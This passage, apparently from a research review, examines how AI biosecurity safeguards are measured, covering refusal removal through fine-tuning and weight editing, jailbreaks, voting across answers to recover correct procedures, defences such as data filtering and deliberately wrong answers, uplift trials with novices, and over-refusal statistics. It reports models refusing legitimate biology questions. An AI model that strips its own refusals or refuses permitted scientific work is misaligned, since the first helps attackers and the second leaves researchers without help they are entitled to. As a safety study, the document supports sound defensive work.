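Hardening made little difference. After the harmful attacks, the ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 10% of requests, and four of its five hardened versions refused between 9% and 13%. The fifth, TAR, refused 38%, but it scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro even before any attack, compared with about 45% for the ordinary model.

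These results depend heavily on the 10% limit. When the researchers dropped it and searched for harmfulness alone, full fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%, where guessing gives 10%. That model still gets a high harmfulness score because the grader does not check whether its answers are correct.

The limit leaves two gaps. It is relative to each model's starting point, so a model that a defence has already damaged can pass with very little knowledge. MMLU-Pro is also a general test. Across 48 pairings of model and attack, large drops in MMLU-Pro usually came with large drops in mathematics, conversation and instruction-following, but they were unrelated to changes on LAB-Bench, a test of biology research skills. Passing or failing may therefore not indicate whether an altered model has kept the skills that a would-be weapon maker needs.

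A model can also appear tamper-resistant because its answers are poor. Averaged over the harmful attacks, Qwen3-0.6B-Base scored 0.76 for harmfulness and the much larger Qwen3-8B-Base scored 0.84. The two refused at nearly the same rate (12% and 10%), and the small model scored lower mainly because its answers were vaguer and less convincing. Among the smallest Llama models, the version trained to follow instructions scored as more harmful than the raw version, partly because it wrote more detailed answers.

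### Multiplying compliance by knowledge

A more direct approach is to measure knowledge separately and combine it with compliance. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, define:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy on hazardous subjects × compliance with dangerous requests

safety gap = effective dangerous capability without safeguards − effective dangerous capability with them

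For biology, accuracy is the model's score on WMDP-Bio, whose questions are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. Compliance is the share of requests the model answers from a set of 283 about biological weapons. The researchers would have preferred a single set of realistic dangerous questions with expert answers, but they knew of none, and publishing one could be a security risk.

The table applies their formula to their published accuracy and compliance rates for Llama models. They removed the safeguards by fine-tuning the models on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers.

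| Llama model | Accuracy afterwards | Compliance before | Compliance afterwards | Capability before | Capability afterwards | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 57% | 2% | 58% | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 3B | 67% | 3% | 70% | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 8B | 73% | 0% | 73% | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 70B | 82% | 18% | 78% | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 405B | 85% | 3% | 80% | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy. The gap between models with and without safeguards generally grows with size, because larger models know more and, once altered, also comply more. With the safeguards on, the smallest and largest models look almost equally safe, so testing only the released versions would have missed a twofold difference between them.

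These figures are probably too low for an attacker who chooses the best method. Directly editing the 8B model's weights to suppress refusal raised its compliance to 98% and left its answers to trivia questions about as good as before. Fine-tuning cut the quality rating of those answers from 93% to 70%, a loss that did not show up in WMDP-Bio scores.

The gap does not measure how dangerous a model is. It dips at 70B because that model already answered 18% of the dangerous requests, which left fewer refusals for an attacker to remove. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, complied with 74% of them before fine-tuning on the harmful examples and 51% afterward, giving a gap of about −0.15. That model had hardly any safeguards to lose, so its negative gap does not make it safer than a model with a gap of zero.

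An attacker with the weights gets the capability in the "afterwards" column, however large the gap between the scores before and after refusal is removed. The gap shows how much help refusals prevent while the model is hosted, and therefore how much protection would be lost if the developer published the weights.

The multiplication also overstates weak models' knowledge. A fully compliant model that knows nothing and guesses on a four-option test would score 0.25. Rescaling accuracy so that guessing counts as zero gives the altered 1B model 0.25 and the 405B model 0.64, which raises the large model's advantage from about 2.1 times to 2.6. The true advantage may be larger still. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, so some of the small model's 57% could come from test-taking shortcuts rather than knowledge.

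Dombrowski and colleagues warn that their measure may instead overestimate capability if models are worse at dangerous questions than at the harmless ones used in their place. Neither factor shows whether a person could use the answers to finish a task. Finding that out requires trials with human participants.

### Filtering the training data

If refusals are so easy to remove, a developer could put the effort into what remains afterwards, for instance by filtering the training data.

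O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, identical except for their data. They used a list of keywords to flag documents that might bear on biological threats. The strong filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of those in the main stage of training. A weaker version used a classifier late in training to keep flagged documents that looked harmless. The filtered models scored much lower than the unfiltered one on hazardous biology and about the same on everything else.

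The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing material by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on 24,453 documents about threat-related biology (roughly 300 million tokens). The filtered models resisted this better than any others they tested. Earlier defences had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

The attack needed little computing, taking 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues expect attackers to have more trouble getting the documents, since the collection they used, together with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to make. Dangerous material would presumably be harder to assemble than a research stand-in. Rosati and colleagues' faster attack has since weakened the claim of durability, but it also needed material to teach the model from.

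To test what happens when the attacker supplies the missing information, the researchers wrote 1,000 questions that a layperson could answer only by reading the abstract of a particular biology paper. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding representation rerouting prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

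How much uplift that leaves is debatable. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage could read it themselves. This argument is convincing when one abstract answers the question, but weaker when the hard part of a project is finding and combining dozens of papers, because a capable model with a search tool could do that work without having memorised any of them.

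### Making the altered model unreliable

In *Fool's Gold* (August 2026), Mark Russinovich of Microsoft assumes that the attacker will succeed in editing out refusals. He leaves the model's knowledge in place but trains the model to give fluent, confident and wrong instructions once refusals have been removed.

The training alternates between two states of the same model. In one, the software simulates the weight edit that removes refusals, and the model learns to falsify a critical detail in its answers. In the other, the model is intact and learns to refuse harmful requests and answer ordinary ones as it did before. A test with a harmless behaviour showed that this method can make a behaviour depend on the edit. Russinovich taught Qwen3-14B to open certain answers with a marker word. After training under the simulated edit, the probability of the marker was 0.5% in the intact model and almost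 100% in the edited one. After ordinary training, it was 78% in the intact model and 0.1% in the edited one.

The main experiment tested eight models on requests about chemical and biological hazards. An AI judge called a flaw fatal if the procedure would fail as written and a layperson would not know why. Seven models met the standards set in advance. The eighth, Qwen3.5-9B, did not, because only 20% of its answers had fatal flaws, half the share the test required. The table gives results for the seven after an attacker removed their refusals. The last column shows how often an attacker could piece together a fully correct procedure by sampling 64 answers and taking a vote on each detail.

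| Model | Fatally flawed, no defence | Fatally flawed, with defence | Correct procedure from 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 90% | 8% |
| gemma-4-31B | 2% | 86% | 25% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 45% | 73% | no valid test |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 7% | 65% | no valid test |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 6% | 62% | no valid test |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 10% | 51% | no valid test |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 13% | 51% | 63% |

The comparison with the undefended models is more informative than the range of 51% to 90%. Nearly half of gpt-oss-20b's answers were useless even without the defence, so the defence added only 27 points there, compared with 84 for gemma-4-31B. Making half of the answers wrong also gives little protection if the correct details keep recurring. Voting recovered a complete procedure for 15 of 24 requests on Qwen3.5-27B but only two on Qwen3-14B, partly because Qwen3-14B repeated the same false details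 often enough for them to win votes.

*Fool's Gold* also shows that StrongREJECT, the harm measure TamperBench uses, can miss fatal flaws in a model's answers. On a set of requests about illegal goods, the edited Qwen3-14B scored 0.74 with the defence and 0.79 without it, so a TamperBench-style comparison would have found almost no difference between the two models. But among answers that scored at least 0.5, 98% had fatal flaws with the defence, compared with 38% without it.

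The Safety Gap Toolkit's formula probably wouldn't detect it either, since the defended models still comply and pass multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge after the edit. Russinovich automatically falsified 24 high-scoring answers on a third benchmark, and none of them lost any points.

By design, the defence does not protect against jailbreak prompts. When the defended Qwen3-14B was jailbroken with its weights unaltered, it refused less than 2% of the time, and 19% of its answers were fatally flawed, about the same as for the original model. The safeguard therefore does not change refusal robustness and barely affects a compliance-based test of tamper resistance, but it can sharply reduce what an attacker gains. A score built from the first two measurements would hardly reflect that benefit.

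These figures call for caution because they come mainly from an AI judge. An independent expert who reviewed a sample confirmed 86% of the judge's fatal verdicts but found many flaws it had missed, including in answers from undefended models. Correcting for this roughly halves the estimated benefit, though it remains positive.

An attacker can also undo much of the defence's effect with outside information. Fine-tuning the defended Qwen3-14B on another model's unchecked answers reduced the share of its answers with fatal flaws from 83% to 30%. The share of correct details rose from 16% to 38%, still short of the undefended model's 53%. The defence also works only if no undefended copy of the model ever becomes public, so it can't protect models already released.

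A wrong procedure can still be dangerous. Reviewers judged 6.9% of the defended models' outputs potentially more hazardous than the correct answer, compared with 1.3% of the naturally flawed outputs. People who download an "uncensored" copy for innocent reasons could receive confident falsehoods without knowing why. Russinovich has not released any of the defended models.

O'Brien and colleagues had tried something similar, mixing documents containing false biology into the last stage of training, but found no convincing improvement over filtering alone. Sometimes the models scored higher on hazardous knowledge. The researchers suspect that the false documents, which another AI had written one by one, did not form a coherent set of wrong beliefs. *Fool's Gold* trains a model to answer wrongly in one particular state, which may be easier to teach. The two studies also used different tests,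 and a model that picks the right option in a multiple-choice test could still write a procedure that fails.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but unable to train such a model from scratch.

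The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly zero and left its general ability intact. A study of refusals alone would have stopped there, but they went on to train the model to be as good as possible at hazardous biology, using specialist datasets, a web browser and exercises in finding errors in laboratory protocols.

The gains varied greatly from one test to another. On a set of written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused, while the altered one outscored human experts. On a test of finding faults in protocols, refusals had never limited the model's score, and it remained below the experts even after targeted training. A single figure for "biology with safeguards removed" would not have shown this difference.

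The altered gpt-oss scored lower than OpenAI's o3 on all but one of the company's biology tests, and roughly the same on tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, the point at which a model gives novices meaningful help towards creating known biological threats. gpt-oss scored slightly higher than the open-weight models of the time on some tests and about the same on others. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune those models, so the comparison probably exaggerates what gpt-oss added.

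This is the most direct of these tests of what is left once refusal is removed, and its result contributed to the decision to publish the weights. But the result is from 2025, and the case for release rested on how the model compared with others. Russinovich describes two open-weight models from 2026, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, as approaching the strongest proprietary systems. The same attack on either could give a very different result.

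The altered gpt-oss fell short of o3 mostly because it was a less capable model, and data filtering does not seem to explain the gap. OpenAI had removed some hazardous text from the training data and roughly halved the amount of certain biology data. Yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which had similar general ability and was trained on the full amount.

### Does weakness count as a safeguard?

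Suppose a developer releases a small open-weight model with ordinary refusal training. Within a day someone removes the refusals, but the altered model is barely more useful than a search engine, so uplift is low. It is unclear whether the developer's safeguards contributed to the low uplift.

One argument for counting a model's weakness as a safeguard is that potential victims of a biological attack have no reason to care whether it failed because of clever training or because the model was poor at biology. Weakness can also outlast refusals, since removing a refusal cannot release knowledge the model never had. O'Brien and colleagues connect their work to "inability" arguments, in which a developer argues that a model is safe because it cannot do the dangerous thing, and cites its resistance to many kinds of tampering as evidence. Filtering deliberately makes a model weak in one subject.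 If that counts as a safeguard, it seems odd to ignore the same ignorance when it arises by accident, because an attacker would face the same obstacle.

The argument against a single number is that it can hide whether the safeguards worked. Llama's refusal training failed at every size, and the altered 1B model was less dangerous than the 405B one mainly because it knew less and gave worse answers. A developer who credited the refusal training with the small model's low score might use the same method on a much larger model and expect the same protection.

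Weakness can also be temporary. Users can add search tools, paste in papers or train the model further, as OpenAI did.

I think the case against is right about safeguards, and the case for is right about risk. The disagreement mostly disappears once two quantities have separate names:

*U*₀ = the uplift the model would give if the developer had added no safeguards

*U*₁ = the uplift that remains after the attacker's best affordable attack

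contribution of the safeguards = *U*₀ − *U*₁

In an invented example, a weak model has *U*₀ and *U*₁ both equal to two percentage points, so its safeguards contribute nothing. A strong model with well-filtered data has a *U*₀ of 20 points and a *U*₁ of six, so its safeguards contribute 14. The weak model is safer to release, even though the strong model has better safeguards. Someone deciding whether to release a model needs *U*₁, where weakness should count fully in the model's favour. The difference, *U*₀ − *U*₁, is more useful for choosing a safeguard for the next model, because it excludes accidental weakness but still counts the effect of deliberate filtering.

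Estimating *U*₀ can be difficult. For refusal training, a developer can use a version of the model that never learned to refuse. For filtering, the proper comparison is a second model trained on the unfiltered data, which means paying for the most expensive stage of training twice. O'Brien and colleagues could afford that at 6.9 billion parameters. For gpt-oss, OpenAI had to use o4-mini instead, which may have differed in ways other than filtering.

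## Refusal rates and the help people actually get

A refusal rate is the share of requests in a test set that a model declines. Developers usually measure it on hosted models that nobody has tampered with. People often read it as a measure of how little the model would help someone planning harm, but it measures this only if the test requests resemble what that person would ask and getting an answer would decide whether they succeed.

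Suppose a harmful project needs 40 pieces of information, only two of which sound dangerous. A model that refuses 95% of openly dangerous test questions may still supply the other 38, and a second model with weaker safeguards may supply the last two. Uplift is large if someone using both models could not have found all this alone. But for a person who gets all 40 answers from a model that never refuses, uplift is close to zero if they have no laboratory, cannot tell good advice from bad, or already own a textbook with the same information.

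Harmless-sounding questions turn up in real cases. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites the person who detonated a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 after asking ChatGPT, among other things, whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. No sensible refusal policy would block that question. A search engine would also have answered it, so the case is weak evidence of uplift.

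Even on a fixed set of requests, a refusal rate mixes how often a model stops risky requests with how often it stops harmless ones. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, wrote 47 sets of three protein-design requests. Within each set the task stayed the same and the target changed, from an ordinary human protein to one from a dangerous pathogen to a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled organism. Across 19 models, refusal rates on these 141 requests ran from 0.1% to 94.6%. To find out which models could tell the requests apart, the researchers used a statistic called Youden's *J*:

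*J* = share of the riskiest requests refused − share of the harmless requests refused

A model scores zero on *J* if it refuses everything or refuses nothing. Grok 4.20 had the highest *J*, at 0.787, but ranked seventh by refusal rate. Half of the 18 frontier models also tended to hedge and then help with the riskiest requests, which doesn't show up in a yes-or-no count of refusals. Even the riskiest requests describe legitimate research, which is a weakness of *J*. One is for a protein that binds a bacterial toxin, which someone developing an antidote might want, so refusing it may not protect anybody.

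A refusal also prevents little if another model will answer. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), a molecular biologist asked six models about a technique for preparing patient samples for genetic analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The biologist scored the answers from two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, at 85% each, and DeepSeek's answer took about three and a half minutes and cost five cents. The test had only one question and one grader, but the refusal clearly inconvenienced a scientist and would hardly have slowed a malicious user.

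### Novices at a computer

The strongest evidence of large uplift from models with their safeguards on comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a February 2026 study by the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. Ten participants from non-scientific fields answered written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between sessions with AI models and sessions with only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and did coding and design tasks, each under one of the two conditions. The longest of the eight sets of tasks allowed 13 hours. People with AI access could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and check one against another.

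The researchers report that AI access made novices 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is an odds ratio, which compares right answers per wrong answer in the two groups. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and a little over 17% with it, a gain of 12 percentage points, or about 3.4 times as high. The gain varied a lot between tasks.

| Task | Internet only | With AI models |
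|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 5% | 28% |
| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 10% | 41% |
| Coding task on DNA fragments | 17% | 78% |
| Long virology design task | 58% | 53% |

The last row is the exception, since the models added nothing on that task. The researchers suspect this is because they gave every participant the scientific paper that the work was based on. If so, a single document was enough to remove the uplift. The researchers also left out part of the instructions for this task by mistake, so its scores are less reliable than the others.

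On three of the four task sets with expert scores, novices with AI outscored the experts. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices usually had up to 90, so it is more informative to compare the novices with the models working alone. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, scoring 49% on a test of molecular biology where assisted novices scored 25%. The novices evidently didn't use all the help available, so uplift could grow as people get better at using models, even if the models and their refusal rates stay the same.

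The study's best-known claim about safeguards is that 89.6% of participants with AI access reported little difficulty getting past them. That figure is the share of participants whose written reflections showed no sign of such difficulty, according to an AI annotator. The reflection prompts did not ask about safeguards, so some of these participants may have met refusals and not mentioned them. The annotator also marked 22% of participants in the internet-only condition as having been refused by a model, compared with 25% of those with AI access, so it was probably counting something besides refusals.

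The questions were also stand-ins for dangerous work. Brown and colleagues found that two Claude models answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, the test that includes WMDP-Bio. When the Scale AI and SecureBio researchers ran four models on the long virology task without human participants, two of the models refused most or all of the prompts. The safeguards of mid-2025 clearly did little to slow novices on most of these tasks, but the 89.6% figure is poor evidence of how those safeguards would perform against openly dangerous requests.

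The study has other weaknesses. Only one or two people attempted each written question under each condition or task allocation, some participants had experience testing language models, and everyone knew whether they had AI access. Some answers were available online.

### Novices in a laboratory

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. It was still unclear whether a novice could use that knowledge to carry out experiments successfully, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a trial designed to test this.

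Of the trial's 153 novices, 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 had the internet alone. Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions over the eight weeks to attempt five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus that makes cells glow green, and measuring RNA. Nobody gave them protocols or told them which materials to use. The models ran without their safety filters, so the trial measured uplift without much of the usual protection.

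The main outcome was completing all three central tasks (cells, DNA and virus). Four people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6.

The interval is wide because hardly anyone succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

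Partial results were more favourable to the models. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059), and those who succeeded with AI did so about six days sooner. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. An analysis added after the trial pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, calls this a positive trend. A modest benefit is most likely, but there may have been none.

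Across the two studies, novices gained a lot from models with safeguards but showed no detectable gain, on the main outcome, from models without filters. Someone who knew only how often the models refused would probably have guessed wrong about which group benefited more. The tasks were too different, however, to determine what the safeguards themselves contributed.

### Why both results can be right

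The most obvious explanation is that answering a question about an experiment is easier than doing the experiment. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, explains the two results this way and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. Consistent with this, both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

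A project with many steps also dilutes help with any one of them. Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, gives the example of seven steps that each have a 50% chance of working, which leaves less than a 1% chance that all seven do. Olvera concludes that help with some steps leaves the overall odds extremely low. Suppose, though, that a model raises three of the seven steps to 90%:

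without the model: 0.5⁷ ≈ 0.8%

with the model: 0.9³ × 0.5⁴ ≈ 4.6%

The person will still almost certainly fail, and uplift is under four percentage points. But success is now nearly six times as likely, which matters if many people try. The calculation assumes that steps succeed or fail independently and that nobody gets a second attempt. Participants in the laboratory trial could try each task as often as they liked, and most still failed.

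Lack of manual skill only partly explains the result, because the models also gave bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the transcripts and laboratory notebooks to see how much the bad advice mattered. They looked at the DNA assembly task, in which participants first had to choose the right fragments from a set of 17, a step that takes analysis at a computer and no laboratory skill.

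Bench work may have been less of an obstacle than the original count suggested. By that count, 56 people in the AI group requested the right fragments and only 12 made the right product. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong fragments. The notebooks showed that 27 people in the AI group used a wrong combination in their last attempt and four more used the wrong method. Only 29 could have succeeded at the bench, and 12 of them did, so the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41%, about twice what the original count implied. The rate could be lower for novices in general, since the people who chose correctly may have been more capable.

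In the trial, ordinary model errors left novices with confident instructions that failed, which is the result Russinovich's defence aims to produce for attackers. These errors are poor protection because developers are trying to remove them. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly written prompts better. A model's uplift can therefore rise from one version to the next while its refusal rate stays the same, and the trial's mid-2025 results probably understate how much current models would help the same novices.

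### Trials from 2026

Two developers published uplift trials of their own models in 2026, and both tested planning rather than laboratory work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's trial of a model before release, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks. Most participants had to have a little relevant education, such as one college course, but no degree in the subject.

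One group wrote a plan using ordinary internet search and revised it the next day with the model's help. A second group had only search on both days, and a third had the model from the start. Comparing the first-day plans measures how much the model helps someone write a plan from scratch, and comparing the first group's two versions measures how much it improves an existing plan. Experts scored each plan's accuracy, completeness and chance of success without knowing which group it came from.

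The model-assisted plans were sometimes rated as equivalent to expert instruction, but the researchers confirmed a material gain over search only for radiological attacks. Instructions can be as good as an expert's and still add little if people can assemble something similar from public sources. The researchers tested the model before Amazon used the findings to decide on safeguards, so uplift from the released version may be different.

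The second trial, reported in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection, compared how much an early version of its Beam model and Kimi K3 helped twenty novices plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The difference was not statistically significant. Reflection concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift, which is more than this trial can support. The trial had few participants and one significant outlier, and comparing the two models with each other does not show what either adds to an internet search. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

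### Subtracting what a weak model can do

Reflection's comparison does fit the narrower question of marginal risk. Brown and colleagues' definition of misuse uplift also takes an existing model as the baseline. They imagine an attacker with a strong model that refuses harmful requests and a weak one that refuses nothing:

misuse uplift = share of harmful tasks completed by attacking the strong model − share the weak model completes alone

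If the weak model completes 40% of the tasks alone and attacking the strong model raises that to 45%, the strong model has contributed five percentage points, regardless of how often it refused. Unlike *U*, this measure involves no human participants. It subtracts the performance of a freely available model, whereas *U* subtracts what a person could do with the internet.

Most existing tests are useless for this purpose because weak models already pass them. Brown and colleagues generated 4,800 candidate biology questions and kept 50 that weak models got wrong, safety-trained models refused, and strong models with few safeguards answered consistently with one another. GPT-5 completed about 1% of the 50 when asked directly. The most effective attack tested raised this to 51%, while the weak model scored close to chance. Asking only direct questions would have produced a nearly perfect refusal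 rate and missed almost all of the help an attacker could get.

The size of that gap depends partly on how the researchers chose the questions, since they discarded every question the weak models could answer. It also depends on the weak model they used as the baseline, Qwen2.5-7B, which is a small open-weight model. A much stronger baseline, such as Kimi K3, would leave less for GPT-5 to add. As free models improve, the misuse uplift of an unchanged hosted model will tend to fall, even as attackers get more help overall.

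### Scoring risk and overcaution separately

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so developers also need automated tests that measure more than the refusal rate. In *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), experts wrote 500 prompts to elicit harmful help with weapons, political violence or crime. Each has a harmless counterpart on a similar topic. One prompt is about repeating a famous robbery with modern technology, and its counterpart is a request for an account of the original robbery.

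The experts also wrote between four and seven yes-or-no questions for each harmful prompt, to test whether an answer gives useful help beyond what is easy to find elsewhere. Three AI judges vote on every question. If the majority says yes to three questions out of five, the answer scores 60. A model's risk score is its average over all the harmful prompts, and its over-refusal score is the percentage of harmless twins it refuses. Lower is better for both. The table shows selected results from Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard, last updated in September 2025.

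| Model | Risk score | Over-refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.0 | 21.1 |
| o3 | 16.0 | 7.4 |
| Claude 4 Opus (thinking) | 24.8 | 1.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30.4 | 13.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March version) | 54.9 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.4 | 0.5 |

Claude 3.5 Haiku scores worse than o3 on both risk and over-refusal. Among the other five models, every reduction in risk comes with more refusals of harmless requests, but the trade-off varies widely. Claude 4 Opus's risk score is 30 points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, and its over-refusal score is half a point higher. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's risk score is only three points lower than o3's, but its over-refusal score is almost 14 points higher. The leaderboard ranks models by risk score alone, with over-refusal in brackets, so a model that refused every request would come first.

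The harmless twins may be so easy that they miss the overcaution scientists complain about. In *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, Mahato (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused about a third of a set of legitimate biology questions, while Gemini 3.5 and o4-mini refused none.

Mahato also used 104 matched pairs of questions to test whether added safeguards could distinguish harmful questions from harmless ones. Both set-ups blocked the harmful versions more often, but he could not rule out that they also blocked as many as 41% and 52% of the harmless versions, well over his limit of 20%. He therefore reports usefulness, blocking of legitimate work, selectivity and hazardous knowledge as separate results. Despite the paper's title, none of these results measures what a person can do with the answers, and Mahato does not claim to have shown a reduction in biological risk.

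The *FORTRESS* risk score comes closer to measuring uplift than a refusal rate does, because the judges look at what an answer offers as well as whether the model gave one. But the judges still grade text, so they could miss fatal flaws in an answer, as StrongREJECT did.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

Developers can also base a model's safety training on what its answers contain. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for GPT-5. Its earlier model, o3, had learned to refuse based on a request's apparent intent. When the researchers asked o3 for technical details about igniting a firework material from a distance, it answered in full, but it refused a slightly more suspicious wording that sought the same information. A refusal test would have scored one success and one failure, although the possible harm was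 the same.

Safe-completion training rewards each answer according to its content:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. Safety is 1 for an answer that fully follows OpenAI's policy, 0 for a serious violation, and somewhere between for a minor one. With invented scores, detailed instructions for something dangerous might get 0.9 × 0 = 0, a bare refusal 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a general explanation with safe alternatives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the model learns to prefer the general explanation. For wrongdoing, the policy's threshold is "meaningful facilitation", meaning the answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. This is close to uplift, but a grader estimates it from the text without observing anyone try to use the answer.

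The researchers compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. The model trained to give safe completions was safer than the other on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on openly malicious ones. Its remaining failures were less severe, and it was more helpful. A comparison of GPT-5 with o3 gave similar results, although those two models differ in many other ways.

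This kind of training makes refusal rates harder to interpret. A model that gives a safe general explanation instead of a flat refusal will seem less strict, even if the explanation doesn't help an attacker any more than the refusal would. The refusal rate could therefore fall between o3 and GPT-5 while safety improves.

Grading answers one at a time misses the uplift that accumulates over a whole project. GPT-5 had already been through safe-completion training, but Brown and colleagues got about half of their answers from it using material the model treated as harmless.

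## Whether safety scores share a common factor

A single number could be useful even though experiments on particular models have shown that refusal robustness, tamper resistance and uplift don't always change together. Height is a fair guide to weight, for example, even though some tall people are thin. If models that do well on one safety test usually do well on the rest, a single hidden trait could account for most of the differences in their scores. A developer could then run the cheapest test and infer the other results.

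In 1904, Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists have since argued that a common factor underlies intelligence. Krakauer (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that one factor captures 40–60% of the variation in human scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 language models on ten capability benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). One number therefore describes general capability fairly well, and several teams checked in 2026 whether the same is true of safety.

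### From answers to factors

Item response theory treats a model as a pupil and each test question as an item that the pupil passes or fails. On a safety test, passing usually means refusing a harmful request. The two-parameter version of the theory gives the chance of a pass as:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is its discrimination, or how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty passes it half the time.

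Suppose two questions both have a difficulty of 0, but one has a discrimination of 2 and the other 0.5.

| Question | Chance of a pass at θ = 1 | Chance of a pass at θ = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp (*a* = 2) | 88% | 12% |
| Blunt (*a* = 0.5) | 62% | 38% |

The stronger model is over seven times as likely as the weaker one to pass the more discriminating question, but only 1.6 times as likely to pass the less discriminating one. A plain pass rate would count both questions equally. Software instead finds the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best explain thousands of answers.

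Factor analysis then uses each model's ability on every benchmark to look for a few hidden traits that could produce the correlations between benchmarks. A benchmark's loading is the strength of its link to a trait, from −1 to 1. If a single trait produces the correlations, the correlation between two benchmarks should equal the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 predict a correlation of 0.72.

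A single trait can explain a sizable share of the variation in test scores and still summarize them poorly. For example, two reading tests might correlate at 0.8, and two arithmetic tests might do the same, with no correlation between reading and arithmetic. One trait with a loading of about 0.89 on each reading test would explain 80% of the variation in reading and none in arithmetic, or 40% overall. Adding a trait for arithmetic would bring the total to 80%. Researchers therefore check both how much variation the traits explain and how well the predicted correlations match the observed ones.

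### Eight benchmarks and 134 models

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied both methods to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 questions. They tested up to 192 models and ran the factor analysis on the 134 with complete scores.

One factor explained 47% of the variation but fitted the data badly. Its RMSEA, a standard measure of error in fit, was 0.32, and researchers usually want less than 0.06. Two factors explained 69% of the variation and three explained 77%. The three-factor model passed another common test of fit, but RMSEA was too high in every model. Some methods for choosing the number of factors indicated two and others three, so the researchers are confident only that there are at least two.

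They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. The table shows which benchmarks belong to each.

| Benchmark | Intended to test | Scoring method | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
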